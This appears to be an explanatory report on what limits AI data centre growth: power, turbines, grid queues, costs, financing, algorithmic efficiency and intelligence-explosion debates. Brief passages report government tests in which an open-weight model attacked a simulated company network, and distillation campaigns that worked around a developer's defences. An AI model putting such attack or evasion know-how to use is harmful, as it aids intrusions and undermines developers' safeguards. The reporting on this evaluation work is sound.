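Data centres are only part of the reason for the turbine shortage. American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, and only a tenth of that was clearly meant to power data centres directly. Utilities in states with many data centres ordered some of the rest. Buyers abroad placed nearly 60% of the world's orders, mostly for other purposes. That implies about 130 GW of orders worldwide in 2025, but the leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year. Companies have also started ordering early because they fear missing out,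 which lengthens the wait.

### Gas turbines on the site

The most common way around the queue for a grid connection, at least in the United States, is to generate power on site. The largest example so far, in Tennessee, is evidently xAI's Colossus 1. It started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines, then scaled them down once it had a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries. By November, developers had planned or begun about 180 GW of on-site power in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware.

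Very little of this capacity is running. The IEA tracked 63 such power plants by satellite, with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, builders had not started on 75% of that capacity, and about 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier. In April, the agency projected 15 to 27 GW worldwide in 2030, which would serve only 9 to 20 GW of actual demand.

The difference arises because turbines break down and need maintenance. A typical one is available between 85% and 95% of the time. Suppose a 1 GW data centre needs twenty 50 MW turbines running at once, each is available 95% of the time, and they fail independently. With 22 turbines, a 10% reserve, fewer than 20 would be working about 9.5% of the time, or 35 days a year. Reducing that shortfall to less than two hours a year takes 26 turbines, or 1.3 GW. If each turbine is available only 85% of the time, it takes 33, or 1.65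 GW.

That calculation gives a result close to the IEA's range of 1.3 to 1.7 GW. Two hours a year is still far more than the five minutes or less that data centres usually aim for, so they also need batteries or diesel generators. The calculation also assumes that turbines fail independently, which is optimistic. If all the turbines depend on one gas pipeline and it fails, they all stop, including the spares.

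Spare machines make on-site electricity expensive. Assuming turbines are available 85% of the time, the IEA estimates a cost of $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a 1 GW site at 70% load, the difference is $740 million to $980 million a year. The site costs $40 billion to $50 billion including chips, so a developer may well pay the premium. In Europe, gas costs about three times as much, and on-site power would cost $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average industrial price of $150. This is a large part of why nearly all such projects are American.

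On-site gas is also a poor fit for a company with climate targets. Burning gas releases about 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh of heat, so a turbine that turns 40% of the heat into electricity emits 0.5 kg per kWh of electricity. The 1 GW site would emit about 3 million tonnes a year.

Connecting to the grid doesn't avoid emissions either. Many technology companies sign contracts with wind and solar farms, but these may be far away, or idle when the servers are busy. Renewables make up nearly half of the electricity data centres contract for, but coal and gas plants generate close to 60% of what they use. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA expects emissions from this coal and gas to rise 70% by 2030. By 2035 the sector would emit about 350 million tonnes a year, which the IEA puts at about 2% of all emissions from electricity generation.

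On-site gas may not save time. A developer who orders a large turbine today may wait as long for it as for a grid connection, and also needs permits and a pipeline. Smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines are an alternative, but Tom's Hardware reports that these are also in short supply, especially their blades.

### Batteries and flexible demand

Because the chips in a large AI cluster calculate and pause together, their power draw can jump suddenly. In one documented case, a block of training computers went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine that is already running changes its output by about half its capacity per minute, which is too slow to follow such a jump. Batteries respond fast enough, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says they are becoming critical for AI sites as a result. The agency expects data centres to have 20 to 25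 GW of longer-duration batteries by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025, in addition to the short-term backup that nearly all of them already have.

A battery can store electricity at night and supply it to a data centre when the grid is short of power. This makes a non-firm connection possible. Under this arrangement, the grid operator connects the data centre early in return for the right to cut its supply when demand is high.

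Suppose a grid has a spare gigawatt in all but 100 hours of the year. A data centre with an ordinary connection has to wait for new lines or power stations to cover those 100 hours. A data centre that can run on batteries or pause work during those hours could connect much sooner, and would be affected just over 1% of the time. Operators can pause training jobs fairly easily. User requests are harder to postpone, although a company with several sites can send some of them elsewhere.

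How much batteries help depends on how long the shortages last. Batteries that cover a few hours are little use in a cold week with no wind, and if the local line is already full at most hours, there is no spare power to charge them. Using them also means depending on China, which has about 99% of the manufacturing capacity for the type most often used for grid storage.

### Local opposition

Some projects stop before they reach the queue. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to figures the IEA cites from Data Center Watch, a tracking group. Some of that money may still be spent on the same sites, since the count includes delayed projects. People object to the noise, pollution and effect on electricity bills, and surveys find broader worries about jobs and AI's effects on society.

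Governments have also held projects back. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has only recently invited applications, for a total of 200 MW. China's leaders have warned against building too many, and developers there have dropped many projects. In the United States, most official policy still favours construction. At least 37 states offered data centres tax incentives in late 2025, but the IEA thinks local opposition could threaten this support.

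### Electricity bills

Residents near data centres often blame them for higher bills. The IEA says in its November outlook that its analysis "does not yet show a clear relationship" between growth in data centre capacity and electricity prices. Both could be right, because prices have risen for many other reasons, including the energy crisis of 2022 and the conflict in the Middle East, and a comparison across many places can miss a real increase at one utility. A clear relationship could still appear, because utilities usually recover the cost of new lines over decades, and many of the lines for this boom haven't been built.

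A new data centre's effect on a utility's other customers depends on what the utility has to build and who pays for it. For example, an imaginary utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, which it recovers by charging the same amount for each of the 10 TWh it sells. A new data centre plans to use 5 TWh.

| Situation | Costs shared by all | Sales | Fixed charge per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1 billion | 10 TWh | 10 cents |
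| Existing lines and plants are enough | $1 billion | 15 TWh | 6.7 cents |
| Upgrades add $600 million a year | $1.6 billion | 15 TWh | 10.7 cents |
| Same upgrades, but the data centre uses half of what it planned | $1.6 billion | 12.5 TWh | 12.8 cents |
| The data centre pays for the upgrades itself | $1 billion | 15 TWh | 6.7 cents for other customers |

Bills fall in the second row because a big, steady customer shares the cost of existing equipment. The IEA compares this to an airline route, where reliably full planes allow cheaper tickets. This saving requires spare grid capacity, which the regions with the longest queues generally don't have.

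The fourth row shows the risk specific to data centres. A utility may spend years building power lines for a data centre that opens late, fills slowly or never opens, leaving other customers to pay for the unused lines. The table leaves out the price of electricity, which can rise for all customers if demand grows faster than generating capacity.

Regulators can prevent much of this through the tariffs they approve. If a data centre has to pay for the capacity it reserves, even if unused, households no longer have to cover the $600 million when the servers arrive late. Such a rule would presumably also shorten the queue, since speculative applications would no longer be nearly free.

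## What a year's delay costs compared with dearer electricity

A developer stuck in a grid queue can wait for its connection or pay more for electricity from on-site turbines. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compare the costs of delay and more expensive electricity, using a financial model they built to find out what makes a country attractive for AI data centres. In the model, opening a year late costs an American site more than paying twice as much for electricity throughout its life.

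### The model site

The model covers a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. That is too small for the largest training runs, but most costs grow in proportion to size, so the researchers expect similar results for a 1 GW site. The model assumes that a large cloud company builds the centre from scratch, pays for it with its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips, which it replaces every four years. Each result is the average of two scenarios, one in which the company waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs gas turbines or engines until the connection arrives.

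The model adds up revenue over twelve years and subtracts the cost of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes. It then adds a value for the site at the end of the twelve years, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

Revenue is the least certain input. In the model, a chip initially rents for $10 an hour, customers use it 70% of the time, and the rent falls as newer chips come out. In May 2026 the lowest advertised price was $10.50, though large customers on long contracts pay less. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, one building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 50,000 of these chips and 103 MW of power for computing hardware. With the same power per chip, and after the model's allowances for cooling and other equipment, a 100 MW site would have about 38,000 chips. They would earn 38,000 × $10 × 0.7 × 730 hours,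 or $194 million a month, which fits the "nearly $200 million" that Phillips-Robins and colleagues report.

Money that arrives later is worth less, so the model discounts future sums by about 6% a year after inflation. On these assumptions, the American site is worth about $10 billion after all costs. The table shows how much of that value the site would lose if one assumption changed.

| Change | Loss of value |
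|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Turbine prices double (turbine version only) | $168 million |
| Hot climate, which raises cooling costs | $60 million |

A six-month delay costs more than half as much as a year's delay because the model discounts in whole years. A slightly longer delay can push a chip purchase worth billions into the next year, where it is discounted more, so the delay looks cheaper than it is.

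### Where the two figures come from

Chips and other IT equipment make up 70% to 80% of a data centre's capital cost, and their prices are about the same everywhere. Land makes up about 1%. At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kWh, 100 MW of electricity for a year costs $66 million, less than 3% of the $2.3 billion the site would earn in its first full year. Electricity's share of revenue grows as chip rents fall, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues put it below 5% in their main case and generally below 10% in the United States. Doubling the electricity price adds $66 million a year, or about $550 million before tax over twelve years after discounting, which is roughly in line with their figure.

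The cost of a delay comes mostly from discounting. In the model, a site that opens a year late also buys its chips later and then earns similar amounts, so the whole project moves back by a year. At a 6% discount rate, this lowers its value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%. For a site worth $10 billion, that is $570 million, close to the model's $543 million. At a 3% discount rate, a site of the same value would lose about $290 million.

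Real delays can cost more than this. If the chips arrive on time and the power comes a year late, the chips spend a quarter of their four-year life in a warehouse. The building at Abilene cost about $3.9 billion, so its IT equipment cost around $3 billion and a wasted year would cost about $700 million. Such waits are uncommon today because chips usually arrive at the end of construction, but they could become more common as companies sign longer contracts with chip designers. A delay may also cause a company that trains its own AI models to fall behind its competitors, which the cost model doesn't include.

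### Time to power by country

Time to power is the time from a project's approval until its first chips are running. The estimates exclude the early search for land and permits, and the year allotted in the model for filling the site with chips.

| Country | Time to power |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

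Most of the other countries take between two and three years. The American figure has the best evidence. In Epoch AI's data on 20 large American sites, those with their own power took 13 months on average and those on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 because queues have grown and the data may favour unusually fast projects, then averaged the two. They are less confident in their figures for the other countries. The UAE's figure is based largely on a single unfinished campus, and the estimate for India's grid is based mainly on two projects by one company.

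The UAE ranks first, with a site there worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, which ranks second. Germany ranks last. The gaps are so small that a change of a few months can reorder the list.

| Change in timeline | Change in rank |
|---|---|
| United States nine months faster | 2nd to 1st |
| United States one year slower | 2nd to 5th |
| India one year faster | 5th to 2nd |
| UAE 18 months slower, for example because of war | 1st to 4th |

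British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. By the model's American figures, paying three times the price would cost about $880 million, while a ten-month delay would cost about $450 million. So expensive power seems to be a bigger handicap for Britain than slow connections. Comparing a year's delay with a doubled price overstates the importance of time in a country where electricity costs more than twice the American price.

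The ranking is also based on equal revenue per chip in every country. When the researchers checked cloud companies' prices in January 2026, prices in most of the ten countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, so 23% more would add about 39%. That would probably move South Korea to first place despite its 40-month timeline. But those prices cover only inference, and they could fall as companies build more data centres there.

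Taxes could also change the ranking, which leaves out the twenty-year tax holiday India has announced for foreign data centre operators. The tax holiday could save an eligible site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year earlier.

### Abilene

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centres across the United States (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). The company Crusoe is building the site, and Oracle owns the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the first phase, of 147 MW, had power within thirteen months. In Epoch AI's timeline, workers were clearing the land at the end of May 2024, the first chips arrived thirteen months later, in June 2025, and the first building was fully running after sixteen months, in late September.

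The Texas environmental regulator approved ten gas turbines in eleven days. The site also had a 200 MW substation from 2022, which Epoch AI considers large enough for the first two buildings. Developers had planned to mine cryptocurrency there, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Only five turbines were in place when the first building opened, and Oracle has described the gas plant as a backup. The substation was probably more important than the turbines, and few developers will find a site that already has one.

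The later buildings took longer than planned. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, reports that the third and fourth were due in March 2026 and still weren't online in June. Epoch AI instead estimates that they started in late May. Problems with power and cooling equipment also shut the site down for days at a time during its first winter. Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings were running by the start of November, and that the site had cost $31.2 billion by then. Cleanview reports that Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic had already passed 1 GW in March using grid power.

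Generating power on site was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive has put the company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but presumably not the chips. A typical data centre costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt without chips. The difference is $820 million to $1 billion for every 100 MW, about as much as an 18-month delay costs in the Carnegie model. At that price, on-site power is worth buying only if it saves about 18 months or more. Turbines are much cheaper in the Carnegie model, where doubling their price adds only $168 million to the site's costs. The comparison is rough, because Crusoe's figure may include extras unrelated to power, and the plant is still useful as a backup after the grid connection arrives.

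In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand Abilene by 600 MW. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* mentions failed financing talks, but also a report that power for the expansion was about a year away. By then, Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, would be available, and OpenAI would have been filling new buildings with older chips. In the Carnegie model, a delayed company buys its chips later, but a company that has to commit to a particular chip now may prefer to go elsewhere.

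Microsoft then agreed to take two new buildings beside OpenAI's, with their own 900 MW power plant, so the location evidently still had some value despite the wait for power.

### When electricity matters more

The model's main result depends on high chip rents. A 1% rise in revenue raises the site's value by about 1.7%, because most costs stay the same. When revenue falls, the site's value and the cost of waiting fall just as steeply, while the electricity bill hardly changes.

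The table applies that ratio to different rents, on the assumption that a one-year delay always cuts the site's value by 5.4% and a doubled electricity price always costs $441 million.

| Initial rent per chip-hour | Value of the site | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| $11.25 | $12.1 billion | $660 million |
| $10.00 | $10 billion | $543 million |
| $8.90 | $8.1 billion | $441 million |
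| $7.50 | $5.8 billion | $310 million |

If rents were 11% lower than Carnegie assumes, doubling the electricity price would cost as much as a year's delay. The highest and lowest rents in the table are the H100's recent rents of $4.50 and $3 an hour, multiplied by 2.5 because the GB200 is faster. Newer chips may earn more than their speed suggests, since they also have more memory and use less electricity per operation. Even so, recent prices don't show which of the two costs is larger. If developers built too many data centres and rents collapsed, a year's delay could cost an owner very little.

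Electricity also looks more important to an operator that rents out data center space to customers who bring their own servers. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* models a 100 MW AI site of this kind. With chips excluded from the costs, differences in electricity prices and cooling needs explain why some regions cost more than others.

### Whether money runs out first

The Carnegie model assumes that the cloud company can pay for the site from its own cash. In 2026 the largest companies could still just about do this. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on data centres and other fixed assets in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

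In the first nine months, the companies invested $496.7 billion and generated $498 billion in cash from operations, according to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Investment grew by 93% in a year and cash from operations by 24%. Google and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

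Three of the four companies spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (cash from operations minus investment) fell to minus $45.2 billion, from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

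The companies can borrow to cover the gap. Together with Oracle, the four issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The Italian report also cites a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies will invest $1,163 billion in 2027 and run about $163 billion short of cash. Companies this profitable can probably raise that much, but investors are getting nervous. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion in market value in one day after its October results, partly because its search business was growing more slowly.

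Microsoft, at least, seems to have been limited more by time than by money. It lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, has much larger obligations relative to its income. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and a return to an operating loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* gives the size of that loss and reports spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. Those commitments equal thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

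Only about $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so compute limited it more than money did. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand grew faster than it had planned. To avoid waiting, it bought $5 billion worth of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long contracts, much as a developer might pay extra for on-site turbines.

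The later payments are riskier because they depend on revenue that Anthropic doesn't have yet. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. If growth slows much further, Anthropic will have to raise more money from investors or lenders. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that the investment company Blackstone expects Anthropic to get a credit rating just below investment grade, which would mean higher interest rates.

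Higher financing costs would make delays more expensive. If the discount rate rose from 6% to 9%, a year's delay would reduce a site's value by about 8% instead of 5.7%, though the site would also be worth less to begin with. Oracle is more exposed to this than the cash-rich companies because it reportedly has negative free cash flow and more than $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments. A company in that position pays interest on its unfinished buildings while it waits for power.

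## Getting more from less compute: DeepSeek, Claude and algorithmic efficiency

A developer short of chips, power or money can also look for training methods that need less of all three. The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests, and DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost under $6 million.

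### What the $6 million covered

In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) counts 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Nvidia designed the H800 for China because of American export controls, as a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, and pretraining took less than two months. At 1.4 kW per chip, the cluster would have drawn about 3 MW, or 2% of the power in the 10^26 FLOP example.

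The chip-hours are plausible. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a twelfth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Over those chip-hours, each chip would have averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about a third of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

The total excludes earlier research and small trial runs, as the report notes. If the final run used less than a quarter of DeepSeek's research compute, as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, all the research would have cost more than $22 million at the same rental price. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's price of $34,000 each would have cost about $70 million. DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the total presumably excludes that model's training.

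Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about two months after DeepSeek's model, is a better comparison for the $5.6 million than an American company's whole budget. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is several times as much as DeepSeek's run.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. Part of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts. For each token, the software scores them and runs only the best matches, along with some shared experts that always run. The model uses only 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the benefit at roughly twofold, based on earlier research. This is much smaller than the 18-fold reduction in parameters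 used per token, because a model that used all its parameters every time would perform better.

This design can fail if the software keeps choosing the same few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score, lowering the correction when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. The correction affects only which experts run, not how much weight their output gets.

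Several other techniques helped:

- **8-bit numbers.** DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which is faster and saves memory. Nobody had shown before that this worked for such a large model.
- **Overlapping communication.** The experts sit on different servers, so chips constantly have to send data to one another. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit, which matters more with the H800's slow links.
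- **Compressed memory.** While writing an answer, a model stores information about every earlier token. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version, which mainly makes inference cheaper.
- **Predicting several tokens.** During training, the model predicts more than just the next token, which improved its test results.

The chips reached only about a third of their 16-bit peak, so part of the gain from faster arithmetic probably offset the extra communication.

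### Where compute-limited developers stand in late 2026

DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them too. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that estimate because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer.

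The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The think tank IFP estimates that this alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead, but that Chinese developers close about half of the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On this account, much of the apparent efficiency depends on compute that other developers have already used. ChinaTalk reports that one Alibaba campaign collected 151 million exchanges with American models. Anthropic says new defences have cut this kind of collection by 90% to 99%, but it expects people to find ways around them.

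DeepSeek also has strong competitors at home. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On a harder test with 41 real software flaws, it outscored earlier open-weight models but never ran its own code on the target, which the best closed models did about 20 times.

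### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic has far more compute than DeepSeek, but its training runs have also been smaller than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes a further part of the statement, that many "used considerably less", and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP.

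At $2 per chip-hour, such a run costs at most about $140 million, a tiny part of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most of Anthropic's compute evidently goes to users and experiments. Kaplan can therefore credit better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

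Anthropic's test scores support the claim about algorithms. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their scores on the company's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140, IT之家 reports. OpenAI's data look similar. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining results changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began improving again with GPT-5.3. Some of the capability gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, so better methods don't account for all of it.

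The disclosure also affects regulation. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, warns that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. backslashN points out that an international agreement that relied on monitoring large clusters would have the same problem. How serious the problem is depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need.

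### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. To measure this, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and plot performance against compute. They then train a model with the new method and use the curve to find how much compute the old method would have needed to match it.

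*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and finds that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP for the same result, so its methods have become about 3.3 times as efficient in a year.

Outsiders can't repeat companies' training runs, so they have to work from published test scores. Old tests are too easy for new models and new tests too hard for old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by giving each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, on the same scale:

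expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. This puts old and new models on one scale, from which they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A 2024 study involving some of the same researchers found 2.8-fold. Giving each model a single capability number is a simplification. Claude models, for example, did better on coding tests than the formula predicted and worse on a test with images.

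The table applies both rates to the example run of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million, with chip prices held constant.

| Time | What 10^26 FLOP is worth in today's terms, sixfold rate | Cost of matching today's run, sixfold rate | Cost, 2.8-fold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | $23 million | $50 million |
| 2 years | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | $3.9 million | $18 million |
| 3 years | 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP | $650,000 | $6.4 million |

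At the sixfold rate, a developer limited to 10^26 FLOP would need just over four years to match what today's methods could achieve with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size of the run forecast for 2030. That loosens the limits a great deal in absolute terms, but it doesn't help a small developer overtake a large one, because both can use better methods. With a sixteenth of the compute, the small developer would need about 19 months of progress to match the large one's present model, and by then the large one would have a better model. IFP's estimate of 13 months is lower, perhaps because the small developer's compute also grows during that time.

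### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculation assumes that a better method helps everyone equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by taking modern improvements out of a small language model and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. Together, all of them made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used for text before the Transformer of 2017. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

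Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. When the researchers trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute because its errors fall more steeply as compute increases. Suppose an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^1.25 to match a Transformer trained with C operations. The Transformer's advantage then grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times the compute makes the advantage ten times as large.

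At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated efficiency gain from switching to early Transformers is 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule for balancing data and parameters contributes a further 3.7-fold gain, and improvements that work at any scale contribute 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change the result a lot.

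For a university group, this would mean that efficiency has improved far more slowly than the headline figures suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold, compared with 32-fold for chips over a decade of Moore's law. A national laboratory is better placed. DeepSeek-V3 used about 250 times the compute of the 2023 reference point, so a developer with a twelfth of Llama's compute already gets nearly all of the Transformer's efficiency gains.

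Finding the next such method could be harder. If it looks mediocre in small experiments, only a developer that can afford large ones will notice it, and that developer may keep it secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that secrecy could slow smaller developers' progress considerably, but argues that they still catch up eventually if some improvements spread.

Better data may help small developers more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes with public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the sixfold estimate, but that estimate also reflects gains made after pretraining.

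### Energy per task and total energy

Better methods and better chips also reduce the energy for each task. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's answer takes roughly 10^14 FLOP. Delays in loading data from memory often slow the chips that run chatbots, and if they hold an H100 to only 10% of its peak speed, the answer takes one second of chip time. At 1.4 kW, that uses about 0.4 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for a little over two minutes. A model that needs a third of the operations, on a chip that does twice as much work per watt, would use a sixth as much energy.

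Total energy use at AI-focused data centres still rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per answer had fallen by two-thirds that year, the centres would have had to produce 4.5 times as many answers to account for the increase. Cheaper answers attract more users, but the tasks have also changed. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was as good as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made inference much more expensive.

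Agents need even more compute. Woodward and Rogoyski say one full attempt at a simulated cyberattack that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in March 2026 cost about £65. That would rent an H100 for about 43 hours at $2 an hour. Running it for that long would use 60 kWh, as much as 150,000 chatbot answers. The attempt probably used less energy than this, because the £65 also has to cover the developer's other costs and profit.

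Chips are scarce, so when a better method frees some of them, developers soon use them for other work. Until demand for AI is satisfied, the number of chips in operation will determine total electricity use, and efficiency will mainly determine how much work those chips do.

### Could AI researchers do without more compute?

AI systems now help find better methods. If they could take over the rest of the work, research might speed up even with a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement would make them better at research. Economists and AI researchers call the extreme case an intelligence explosion. But researchers, human or AI, would still need compute to test new ideas.

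Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well research labour can replace research compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the S-curve above). In a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, 1,000 times as much labour with the same compute has these effects:

| σ | Research output |
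|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 266 times as much |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | twice as much |
| 0 (no substitution) | no change |

Whitfill and Wu reached opposite conclusions with two models. In their main model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. The other model accounts for the need for experiments to grow along with frontier training runs, and its elasticity of substitution (σ) is close to zero. For example, 10^27 FLOP is enough for 1,000 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, but for only ten of 10^26. If only the larger experiments are informative, even a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

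The crux is therefore whether small experiments are good enough. The results on scale-dependent methods suggest that they sometimes aren't, but there is little data, and Whitfill and Wu had to construct their own measures of companies' compute and wages. The question was still open a year later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed, for the same reason. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the compute that runs the AI researchers but not the compute their experiments need.

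Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that spending on compute drives progress in algorithms. In their model, if compute grows more slowly, so does the length of the tasks AI can complete. The model rules out an intelligence explosion from software alone by assumption, so it isn't evidence against one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or training compute. They calculate that, roughly, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising recently. Shortages of compute for experiments could lower it again.

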